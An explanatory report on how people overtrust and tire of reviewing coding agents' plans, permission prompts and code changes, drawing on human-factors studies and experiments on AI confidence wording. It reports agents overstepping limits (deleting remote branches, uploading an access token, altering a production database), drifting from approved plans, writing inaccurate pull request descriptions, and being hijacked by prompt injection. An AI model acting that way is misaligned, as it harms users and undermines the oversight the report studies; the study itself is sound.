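# Overtrust and review fatigue when people check long agent plans and code changes

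## What people are asked to check when an agent works for them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a web browser or a file editor. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot take a request in ordinary language, read through a project's files, run commands and change the code. The person who made the request remains responsible for the result and can check the work at up to three points. The agent may propose a plan before it starts, may ask permission for single actions while it works, and hands over a code change at the end. The person's approval is a safeguard only if they would have rejected a bad plan, action or change. Overtrust and review fatigue can make such a rejection less likely. Overtrust means relying on a system more than its reliability in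 the case at hand warrants, and review fatigue is a decline in scrutiny over repeated or long review.

A hypothetical task illustrates what a person has to check on each occasion. A developer at an online shop asks an agent to let customers reset a forgotten password through an emailed link that expires after one hour.

### The plan

In Claude Code, the developer can start in "plan mode", where the agent reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan, normally without editing the source code. For the password task, the plan might have five steps: find the login code, add a database table for reset links, write the email, build the page where the customer picks a new password, and write tests. According to Anthropic, the developer then has three options: approve the plan and switch to "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions instead of the developer;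 approve it and review each edit by hand; or send the agent back to planning. The developer can also edit the plan in a text editor. The approval screen in xAI's *Plan Mode* is similar and lets the developer comment on single lines.

By choosing the first of Anthropic's options, the developer accepts the plan and sets how much of the later work they will see, all with one keystroke.

A plan can have the wrong goal, leave out a step or hide a decision that the developer would have wanted to make. For example, none of the five steps above disables a reset link after a customer has used it. Because no line of the plan is false, the developer can notice the gap only by comparing the plan with their own understanding of how password resets should work. They also need to know the project, since the shop may have a second login system for staff that the plan ignores. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026),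 in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers supervise coding agents and asked them to draw their own workflows. One developer included the situation, the success criteria and the cautions in a plan. Another said that a plan cannot hold everything the developer intends, and that the agent fills the gaps with guesses that the developer discovers only when reviewing the finished work.

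Even a faultless plan doesn't guarantee what an agent will do. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) calls the plans in current coding agents advisory because nothing enforces them. The model chooses each action based on everything in its context, so the plan may lose influence as error messages and file contents accumulate. The study covered plans that toolmakers write into an agent's standing instructions, but plans that a user has just read and approved seem likely to have the same weakness. Anthropic likewise distinguishes in its documentation between permission rules, which the Claude Code software enforces, and prompt instructions, which affect what the model attempts but not what the software allows.

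Liu and colleagues measure departures from a plan in three ways, which form a useful list of what someone approving a plan cannot count on. Their standard plan for repairing a bug has four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it, and validate the patch.

- Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur at all. An agent that reads some files, patches the code and submits has skipped two phases of four and scores 0.5.
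- Order is the share of phases whose first occurrences come in the planned sequence. An agent that tries to reproduce the bug before it has looked at the code, and then does the rest in order, scores 3/4.
- Fidelity falls when the agent adds kinds of work that the plan never mentioned. It is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases, planned or observed.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three (the cube root of their product), so a high score on one cannot fully make up for a low score on another. Someone who approves the password plan can't be sure that the agent will write tests just because the fifth step is "write tests". Plan mode also doesn't always prevent changes to the project before approval. xAI warns that its version blocks the agent's editing tools but not the shell, and a shell command can write to a file.

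### The permission prompt

Once work begins, the agent pauses before some actions to ask for approval. In Anthropic's example for Claude Code, the prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`) and a question asking whether to proceed. The developer can say yes, say yes and stop being asked about commands that begin the same way, say yes and switch to auto mode, or say no.

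Products differ in which actions trigger an approval prompt. In Claude Code's "Manual" mode, most shell commands and file edits need approval, but file reads inside the project do not. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its usual setting lets the agent edit files and run commands inside the project folder without asking, but requires approval to edit files elsewhere or reach the network. Because the two products ask about different actions, comparing how often their users approve prompts would reveal little about the users.

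In the password task, suppose the agent asks to run the command that adds the new database table. The command is correct and part of the plan, but the connection settings on this machine point to the shop's live database, which the agent has mistaken for a test copy. The prompt may not show that the database is live. To judge the request, the developer must know what the command does and what it will act on, and must decide whether the original request covered this kind of action.

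Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager, pursuing the user's goal by means the user would not have allowed. It may make an honest mistake about what an action will affect. Text planted in a file or web page may hijack it, an attack called prompt injection. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic had not seen in practice. In three incidents from the company's internal log, one agent deleted remote branches (lines of development stored on a shared server) after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and a third attempted to change the structure of a production database. A person could read every line of code those agents wrote and find no sign of these actions, because the harm came from commands that affected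 other systems. To prevent it, someone would have had to check the commands before they ran.

The short description that a person sees with a command at a prompt is a weak guide, because the agent wrote it. When Anthropic built the automatic reviewer for auto mode, it withheld the agent's prose and command descriptions from the reviewer so that the agent could not talk it into a bad decision.

Approving one command can also approve later ones. If the developer accepts a shell command and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves a rule that applies to later sessions anywhere in that repository (the project's stored files and their history). These rules match the text of commands, and a broad rule can permit many of them. Anthropic gives the example of `devbox run *`, a rule for a tool that runs other programs. The rule would also permit `devbox run rm -rf .`, a command to delete the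 current folder.

Fewer of these prompts now reach people. Anthropic began making auto mode the default for Claude Code in August 2026, and recent versions start in it on every subscription plan unless the user or an administrator chooses otherwise. In auto mode, Claude Code still prompts the user when one of the user's own rules requires it, or after the automatic reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Codex offers a similar automatic reviewer, though OpenAI describes sending requests to the user as the default.

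### The diff

The developer receives the finished work as a diff, which shows the lines that a change adds and removes. They may look at it on their own machine, edit by edit or all at once, or the agent may open a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews before it is merged into the project. The password change might run to 600 lines in 14 files, with a tidy description and passing tests.

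In this example, the agent's code for password reset links also contains a fault. It records when each link should expire but never checks that time against the clock, so links work forever. The tests pass because the agent tested a fresh link but not an old one. This is a silent defect, a fault in code that passes the checks the reviewer can see. Each line of the diff does what it appears to do. A reviewer catches the fault by remembering the one-hour limit in the original request and looking for the line that enforces it. To catch other faults, the reviewer needs to know about code outside the diff. For example, if the shop locks an account after five failed logins, the new reset page may let an attacker bypass the lock, which is in a file the agent never changed.

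The developers in Park and colleagues' study treated checking the agent's work as a separate stage, in which they read the diff, ran tests and tried out the feature. One looked for "the gap between my intent and the result". In one of the online discussions the study also draws on, a developer described checking whether the agent had added work outside the plan, and counting such work as a problem even when it looked reasonable. Reading a pull request's description can't replace these checks, because the description may be wrong. Researchers call a mismatch between the description and the code "message-code inconsistency", and *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) extends research on it from human-written messages to agent-written ones.

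GitHub's rules for its Copilot agent build human review into the process of merging code. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* asks people to review the agent's pull requests as thoroughly as any other contribution. Where a project requires approvals, approval from the person who gave Copilot the task does not count, so someone else must approve. By default, the project's automated workflows, which usually include its tests, also wait until a person presses a button to run them. Workflows can hold passwords and access tokens, so the reviewer must judge whether the change is safe to run before knowing whether the tests pass. Pressing the button is more like answering a permission prompt than reviewing code. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) acknowledges that the wait slows work down and explains that administrators can remove it.

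The reviewer may also see another AI tool's opinion of the change. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that since September 2026, every Copilot review has included an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. An administrator can also let Copilot's approval count toward the required number of approvals, though this setting is off by default.

Reviewing the 600 lines, however carefully, would not undo the command that ran against the live database. The reviewer also could not have found the missing expiry check in any prompt or in the plan, which at most would have included the line "links expire after one hour".

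### How to tell whether a person is checking

Whether a person overtrusts an agent depends on the task. An agent might get nearly all small text changes right but half of its database changes wrong, and a developer who skims both kinds equally is overtrusting it on the database changes. Calibration, by contrast, is how closely a person's confidence matches how often that person is right. A developer who is 90% sure of each of a hundred verdicts on diffs is well calibrated if about 90 are right, and overconfident if only about 70 are. Someone with an accurate idea of how often the agent fails may still overtrust it by approving its work unread because a deadline is close.

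Three rates describe what a reviewer does. The approval rate is the share of all requests that the person approves. The catch rate is the share of faulty items that the person stops or corrects. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the person stops. The catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a person who stops every item has a catch rate of 100%.

Only the approval rate is easy to collect, because software can log every yes and no, but people can learn little from it. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 permission requests are harmful and the rest are harmless.

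| Reviewer | Approval rate | Harmful requests caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every request correctly | 99% | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Catches half the harmful ones | 99.5% | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| Reads nothing, approves all | 100% | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| Reads nothing, refuses 30 at random | 97% | 0.3 of 10 on average | about 30 |

One percentage point separates the perfect reviewer from the one who reads nothing. The reviewer with the lowest approval rate, who might look the most careful in a log, catches almost nothing. If p is the share of requests that are harmful, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

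approval rate = 1 − p·c − (1 − p)·f

When 1% of requests are harmful, a reviewer who catches all of them has an approval rate only one percentage point lower than a reviewer who catches none, and a slight change in how often harmless requests are refused can hide that difference. A high approval rate alone therefore doesn't show that people aren't checking, but it becomes informative once the share of harmful requests is known. If 100 of 1,000 requests were harmful, a reviewer who approved 99% of all the requests would have refused only 10, and so could have caught at most a tenth of the harmful ones.

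Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic infers that many users are clicking by reflex, but grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The inference may be right, but a careful user with a well-behaved agent would have a similar approval rate. Anthropic also ran the kind of test that can distinguish reflexive from careful approval. It hired testers for a coding study, replaced one permission prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

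To measure what share of faults reviewers catch, researchers must either plant known faults or have someone independently establish which items were faulty. Planting faults gives a clean count, but the planted faults may be easier or harder to spot than the ones agents really produce. Sorting real cases afterwards avoids this problem. Anthropic did this to test its automatic reviewer, collecting real overeager actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or where it was flagged later. But such a collection cannot include harm that nobody noticed, which is the harm that matters most for judging human review.

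Laboratory studies of how people monitor machines, and controlled experiments with agents' plans, prompts and code, can measure what share of faults people catch, because the experimenter knows where the faults are. Records of use show what people approve and how quickly, but usually not which approvals were mistaken. Surveys and interviews capture what developers believe and say about their own checking. Trials of remedies can measure whether a change to the review makes people catch more faults.

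## Why people miss rare faults in reliable machines

Since the 1940s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have measured what share of faults people catch. Their participants watched radar screens, control panels and luggage scans rather than code, and missed rare faults for several reasons that call for different remedies. A break may help a developer who has been reading diffs for an hour, but it probably won't help one who has stopped looking because the agent has been right all week.

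### Long watches

During the Second World War, British radar observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched for the blips of German submarines. Though well trained and highly motivated, they missed more blips as the watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked for research into the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it in the laboratory. In his "Clock Test" of 1948, people watched a pointer that moved around a dial in single steps and reported the occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on tank crews' attention, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Many later experiments confirmed that people detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch, an effect called the vigilance decrement. The decline was typically complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and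 at least half of it came in the first 15.

If the same holds for agents, a developer who reviews without a pause should catch a smaller share of faults after half an hour than at the start. Mackworth found that breaks and shorter watches helped. People also detect fewer signals when the harmless events around them come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same, so developers should check an agent's prompts less well when they arrive in quick succession than when they are spread out. And when signals can appear in several places, people favour the places where signals are most likely. A developer with four agents running would tend to neglect the one that has caused the least trouble.

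The decrement can reflect a growing reluctance to report signals rather than a poorer ability to see them. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such experiments, separates sensitivity (how well a person can tell a signal from a non-signal) from the criterion (how much evidence the person wants before reporting one). *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites many studies in which sensitivity held steady while the criterion became stricter, perhaps because participants had learned how rare the signals were. Sensitivity seems to fall only in very demanding tasks, with faint signals, fast events or a load on memory.

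A stricter criterion can be quite reasonable. Suppose that a share p of permission requests is harmful. Call the evidence ratio the number of times likelier a reviewer's observations would be if the request were harmful than if it were harmless. The reviewer keeps expected costs lowest by refusing whenever

evidence ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a needless refusal / cost of a miss)

When half of all requests are harmful and both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold for refusing is 1. When only 1% are harmful, it rises to 99, so a reviewer who has learned that harm is rare should approve nearly everything. But if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless refusal, the threshold at the same 1% rate drops to about 0.1, and the reviewer should refuse even when the evidence moderately favours the request. Reviewers who drift towards approval because harm is rare are making a mistake only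 if they forget to weigh how bad each error would be, and a rest break would not correct that.

Psychologists also disagree about why sustained watching is hard. One account is that it uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. Another is that monotonous work bores people and their minds wander. The experiments in *Vigilance and Target Detection* don't settle the matter. Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once and found that performance declined from the first signal, which suggests exhaustion. Adams and colleagues used 6 to 36 signal sources. People missed signals throughout, but their performance declined little or not at all over several hours. That fits boredom better, because the busier task may have held their attention. Loeb and colleagues then found that extra mental demand helps only up to a fairly low level, beyond which the decline returns. Fisk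 and Schneider gave people several hundred practice trials, until some tasks had become automatic, and found a decline only in the tasks that still took effort.

Agent users may face both exhaustion and boredom. Reviewing a dense 600-line diff seems more likely to exhaust them, and the natural response would be shorter reviews. Answering forty near-identical prompts seems more likely to bore them, which would call for more varied work.

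### Unbroken runs of success

People who see a machine succeed again and again may monitor it less closely, even when they aren't tired. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of this complacency. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of the routine's failures than those with variable reliability.

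In the same study, people whose only task was monitoring detected failures very efficiently, whatever the pattern of reliability. Complacency therefore seems to occur only when people have other work to do at the same time. Developers often start an agent so that they can do something else meanwhile, which is the condition in which Parasuraman and colleagues found complacency. A developer who sets everything else aside to read a diff should be much less prone to it.

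In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. This suggests that experienced developers are not immune.

The psychologist Neville Moray objected to the word "complacency". A person watching several things has to look away from each of them some of the time, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. A missed failure therefore does not prove complacency. To prove it, an experimenter would have to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often.

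His objection applies with some force to code review. Suppose that reading a change properly takes 10 minutes and reveals half of the faulty ones, and that each missed fault takes 20 hours (1,200 minutes) to repair. If p is now the share of changes that are faulty, reading saves an average of p × 0.5 × 1,200 minutes per change, which exceeds the 10 minutes spent only if p is above 1 in 60. It is therefore sensible for a developer to skim the work of an agent that errs once in 100 changes, but not of one that errs once in 20. If a fault could expose customers' accounts, and that harm is equivalent to 2,000 hours of work, the break-even point falls to 1 in 6,000.

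The 1993 result is some evidence against the charitable reading. For some participants in the constant-reliability condition, the routine was always poor, so a sensible watcher would have monitored it closely. Still, a count of missed failures does not show where people were looking, so it cannot fully answer Moray. Silent defects also make it hard to judge how much checking is sensible. That depends on how often the agent errs, which a developer learns mainly by checking. Once the developer stops, undiscovered faults look like successes, and their estimate of the agent's reliability can rise even though the agent has not improved.

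### The same prompt again

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence. It depends on the number of exposures rather than on elapsed time. Security researchers have studied it in people who see computer warnings. They use a theory that the brain forms a model of a warning when a person first sees it, compares later warnings with the model, and responds less when they match. Anderson, Vance and colleagues reported in 2016 that activity in the brain's visual areas fell as people saw the same warnings repeatedly in one session, and fell less if the warnings' appearance kept changing.

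A single session cannot show whether attention recovers after a rest, so Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned participants' brains and tracked their eyes over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings recovered partly overnight, but not enough to offset the overall decline. Warnings held attention better when their appearance varied through an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The group then ran a three-week field experiment in which people saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their own mobile devices. By the end, nearly 80% of those who saw changing warnings were still behaving safely, compared with 55% of those who saw fixed ones, according to Temple University's *Tuning out security warnings*.

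Earlier studies, summarised by Vance and colleagues, suggest that people take in little of a warning once they are habituated to it. After Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) showed people the same dialog box many times in quick succession, only 14% noticed immediately when its contents changed. Sunshine and colleagues (2009) found that participants remembered their answer to one warning and repeated it for another, even when the risk or the context was different. Vance and colleagues criticise such laboratory studies for showing far more warnings in one sitting than people normally see. That criticism applies less to agents, whose users can see dozens of prompts in an afternoon. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, concluded from five days of brain imaging that single-session studies can validly stand in for longer ones.

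Permission prompts seem likely to produce habituation, because the box and its options stay the same while the command, which is the part that matters, changes. If they do, the catch rate should fall with each further prompt and recover only partly by the next morning. A tool could show fewer prompts or vary how they look. However, a prompt that regains a developer's attention doesn't give them knowledge they lack. The developer whose agent wants to add a table to the live database could look closely at the prompt and still think the database is a test copy. The field experiment also measured whether people obeyed warnings, not their catch rate.

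### Faults that almost never occur

People may miss a fault because it is rare, even when they are rested, attentive and have nothing else to do. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures that somewhat resembled luggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. This is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that after many correct "nothing there" answers, people start to end each search sooner.

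Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the finding that people miss rare targets more often than common ones, then largely eliminated the effect by letting people correct their answers. Twenty young adults each searched 1,400 pictures for tools, and half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Share of pictures with a tool | Missed, no correction possible | Missed, correction possible |
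|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before their corrections, the second group had missed about as many tools as the first (8%, 19% and 27%). Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool but had already pressed the wrong key out of habit. Response times support this conclusion. People who could not correct themselves answered 231 milliseconds faster on average leading up to a miss than leading up to a hit, and they slowed down after a miss even though nobody had told them they were wrong.

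Only ten people had the correction key, though, and their miss rate rose from 4% to 10%, which is too small a difference to confirm or rule out with so few people. Later work disputes that the misses are mostly slips of the finger. Fleck and Mitroff report that Wolfe's group had penalised people for answering too fast and found that miss rates stayed relatively high. *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015) used eye tracking and rapid sequences of pictures to separate failures to perceive a rare target from early quitting and motor error, and its title indicates that perception is part of the problem. If an agent proposes a command that deletes a folder, an "undo" button would help a developer who realises the mistake a second after approving it, provided that the tool can still stop or reverse the command, but it wouldn't help one who never noticed the deletion.

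People's ability to find a fault also depends on how rare that kind of fault is, not only on how rare faults are overall. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* drew on millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players inspect luggage. Of the game's 78 kinds of forbidden item, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 27% of these ultra-rare items, compared with 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. A reviewer who finds something wrong in every third diff may therefore still be poor at finding a missing expiry check, if they usually find clumsy naming or a forgotten test.

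The low-prevalence effect predicts that people will neglect whatever is rare from early in a session and keep neglecting it, whereas the first three mechanisms predict a steady decline. Effort may not help much. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, which presents research on breast-cancer screening, argues that people have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over this neglect, and that telling oneself the search is important is not enough. Practice with more frequent targets looks more promising. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports several studies in which people who had trained with frequent signals later did better at detecting them, even after the signals had become rare.

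### A verdict that replaces the search

In most of these experiments, people have to find the signal themselves. An agent's output also includes claims about its work, such as a description of the command, a summary of the change and a statement that the tests pass. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such output instead of looking for evidence oneself. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission when they follow the machine's incorrect advice. The developer with the password change would make an error of omission by skipping the expiry code because an automatic reviewer had flagged nothing in it, and an error of commission by approving the change because of an incorrect statement in its description that links expire after an hour.

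In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in beginners and experts, and in teams as well as individuals. They also concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which is discouraging for developers who tell users to check the output carefully. They argue that automation bias, which psychologists had treated as a bias in decision-making, also depends on attention and overlaps with complacency, because in both cases the person has not looked closely at the available evidence.

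Even so, automation bias should appear on the first diff of the day, before the developer has tired or the agent has built up a run of successes. It should weaken if the developer inspects the change before reading the agent's description of it.

### Skills that fade with disuse

The person left to supervise a machine may also lose the knowledge the job requires. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made this argument about chemical plants, power stations and aircraft. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, chiefly watching for trouble and taking over when it comes. Taking over usually requires unusual actions, so the person who does it needs more skill than average. But skills fade without use, and people learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time depended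 on skills that operators had learned through manual control and that the next generation would not have.

Operators also need to know what the plant is doing. Manual operators would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been monitoring lacks that knowledge and must act on very little information. A developer who opens a pull request after an agent has worked for an hour is in a similar position, because they did not see which files the agent read or which approaches it tried and dropped.

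Bainbridge also argued that if a computer took over because it decides better or faster than a person, the person cannot follow each decision and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. To let someone check the details, designers would have to make the computer use methods and a speed that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient.

Bainbridge claimed, citing Mackworth, that nobody can keep effective watch for rare events for more than about half an hour, but a drop of about 10% in accuracy is much milder than that. People do better when signals are frequent, but Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting the system if faults were added artificially. That warning applies to making the machine itself fail more often. Planting a harmless test fault and telling the person about it straight afterwards seems less damaging, because the machine's real record stays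 intact.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that human-factors researchers treat the variability of human performance as a liability to remove or control, although few of their own solutions would work without it. In the password task, for example, someone might wonder, without a checklist prompting them, whether a customer can use the same reset link twice. Experiments that count misses of a known target don't count questions like that. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), agree with Bainbridge and extend her argument to AI agents.

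### Telling the mechanisms apart

| Mechanism | When people should miss more faults | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | After many minutes of continuous checking | Breaks, shorter sessions, a slower pace |
| Complacency | After steady results, while busy with other work | Undivided attention, a visible failure |
| Habituation | After many similar prompts, partly carrying over to the next day | Fewer prompts, changes in appearance |
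| Low-prevalence effect | Throughout, for whichever faults are rare | A chance to correct, practice with frequent faults |
| Automation bias | Whenever the agent or another tool offers a verdict | Looking at the evidence before the verdict |
| Loss of skill (Bainbridge) | After weeks or months without doing the work | Regular hands-on practice |

Habituation, the vigilance decrement and complacency are hard to tell apart in an ordinary working session. After an hour, a developer may have approved forty prompts and watched forty commands run without harm. If they then approve a dangerous one, the cause could be the time spent, the number of prompts or the run of successes, or they might have approved it at the outset. Data from real sessions can show that checking declined but will rarely show why. An experimenter can do better by changing one thing at a time. Giving two groups the same hour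 but different numbers of prompts would separate habituation from the vigilance decrement. Letting the agent fail visibly halfway through would test for complacency. Planting the same dangerous command at the start for some people and at the end for others would show whether checking declines at all.

### How reviewing differs from keeping watch

Mackworth's participants knew they were looking for a double step, and Wolfe's knew they were looking for a tool. A code reviewer has to work out what would count as wrong. A reviewer who had forgotten the one-hour limit would not notice the missing expiry check, even with perfect attention. That kind of knowledge hardly matters in the laboratory tasks, so the figures from them may understate how much reviewers miss and can't be used to estimate it.

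When the idea of what counts as wrong is open-ended, rare faults could even lead people to report more problems rather than fewer. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that when targets are rare, people typically report fewer targets of any kind, including false alarms. In prevalence-induced concept change, however, people widen their idea of what counts as clear examples become scarce, and they start reporting borderline cases. A reviewer of nearly faultless code might therefore approve everything, or might start objecting to variable names, and neither habit would catch the missing expiry check.

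Speed matters as well. Fleck and Mitroff's participants took less than three seconds per picture on average, and airport screeners take three to five seconds per bag. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 a day, so Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty answers explain what radiologists miss. They cite a large radiology study that found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy. The Scientific American article, however, suggests that rarity may account for about half of the cancers missed in breast screening, so it is uncertain how far the effect extends to slow, expert work. The laboratory results probably apply best to permission prompts that people answer in a few seconds, much as screeners check bags. Reviewing a diff is more like reading an X-ray, because the reviewer can take their time, go back to an earlier file and change their mind until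 the code is merged, whereas a command may do its damage as soon as someone approves it.

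## Experiments on fluent wording and stated confidence

A developer reviewing a finished change often reads the agent's description before the code. The agent might describe a password-reset change by writing "Reset links expire after one hour", or "Reset links should expire after one hour, but I have not tested an old link". The code is the same in both cases, and the links never expire. If the developer approves the change more readily with the first description, the wording has affected the decision.

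A developer can sometimes reasonably check a change less carefully because the agent's summary sounds confident. Suppose that 100 of an agent's 1,000 changes are faulty, and that it writes a confident summary for 90% of its sound changes but only 60% of its faulty ones. Then 870 changes have a confident summary, of which 60 (7%) are faulty, and 130 have a hedged one, of which 40 (31%) are faulty. A developer short of time should read the hedged ones first. But if the agent writes confidently about every change, its tone doesn't help distinguish faulty changes from sound ones, and a developer who checks less carefully because of it is overtrusting the agent.

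To show that wording causes overtrust, an experiment must show that the wording makes people accept more wrong items. If clear comments lead people to accept more good code, the comments have helped them. A study that uses only correct items can't distinguish this benefit from overtrust. Experiments also need to measure accuracy and confidence separately, because an AI's answer can make people surer without making them right more often.

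### Length

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) that longer explanations make people more confident in an answer. They showed 301 people multiple-choice or trivia questions with a language model's answer and its explanation. Between 50% and 63% of the answers were correct, depending on the model. Each person estimated the probability that each of 40 answers was right.

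In the first experiment, people read the models' ordinary explanations. To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the estimates into bins (0–10%, 10–20% and so on, for example) and calculated

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of estimates in the bin) × |average confidence − share correct|

With GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, readers' calibration error was about 0.29, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic. For comparison, someone who is 90% sure of every answer when 60% are right has an error of 0.30. The models' internal confidence, meaning the probability a model assigned to its own answer, was much better calibrated, but readers never saw it.

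The researchers also measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%. The rate was 75% to 78% for the models' internal confidence and 59% to 60% for readers' confidence. The explanations gave readers very little of the models' useful information about their own errors.

The second experiment varied length. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. Bare answers had about nine words and gave no reason. People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare answers. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 54% with long explanations and 57% with bare answers. The longer explanations must therefore have raised their confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones.

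Length did not indicate whether an answer was correct in this experiment, because each question appeared about equally often in every style. An agent's longer explanations might accompany better work, in which case trusting them more would be reasonable. The gap between bare answers and short explanations may also reflect the presence of a reason rather than the number of words. The comparison between short and long explanations isolates length better, but it relies on people's stated beliefs, and believing an answer more strongly does not always lead people to accept it.

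### Hedges

*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of hedging on 404 people who answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers contained first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. An exploratory analysis suggested that they improved because they followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but") had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

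Steyvers and colleagues found much the same effect on confidence with other kinds of question. With all three models, people trusted answers that began "I am sure" most, followed by "I am somewhat sure" and then "I am not sure". But the answers sometimes differed in more than this wording. In one example, a model that the researchers had told to sound unsure about two colliding carts added a spurious doubt about their direction of travel, so readers saw a weaker argument as well as a hedge.

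A hedge is useful only if it appears on the answers most likely to be wrong. The researchers simulated such hedging by keeping only the judgments where the hedge matched the model's internal confidence. In those judgments, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Their own answers did not become more accurate, though. Most participants knew too little to improve on the model. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, against 39% for the model on the same questions. A developer who reads "I have not tested an old link" is better placed, because they can test one. But an agent that never considered old links has no reason to hedge about them, so honest hedging would do little to expose the faults the agent overlooked.

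An AI's stated confidence may also affect how people judge their own abilities. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI system expressed. People who had worked with a highly confident system remained surer of themselves after they stopped using it, and real-time feedback only partly removed the effect. If the same happens in code review, a confident agent could make developers surer of their own checking as well as of the agent's code.

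### Why wrong answers can sound right

Steyvers and colleagues offer two conjectures about why models explain doubtful answers so confidently. The first is that a model, having committed to an answer, produces whatever text best fits it. The second is that training could make explanations more convincing than the answers deserve, because developers commonly adjust models towards the responses that human raters prefer, and raters tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing.

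Mitchell and colleagues review later studies showing that people's approval can be a poor guide in other ways. People preferred and trusted models that validated them too readily. In real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, some users gave favourable ratings even as their beliefs or actions became less aligned with reality. Both results give reason to expect problems if developers train agents on users' approvals, though neither shows that training made errors harder to detect.

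### Comments in code

Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, tested whether comments in AI-written code affect how much of it programmers adopt. Comments are notes that explain code to people and don't affect how it runs. The final sample was 173 people with JavaScript experience. Each spent up to ten minutes alone on a programming puzzle, then received a solution written by ChatGPT, with or without comments, and could use as much of it as they liked.

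The researchers measured adoption by comparing the submitted code with the AI's solution, line by line and by structure. They ignored comments, so people could not score higher by copying them. Programmers who received the commented version adopted more of the code. With a combined similarity score as the outcome, the coefficient was 0.336 (p = 0.027), or about a third of a standard deviation if the score was standardised in the usual way. The evidence is modest. The paper prints p = 0.46 for the model as a whole, although the test statistic implies about 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 threshold.

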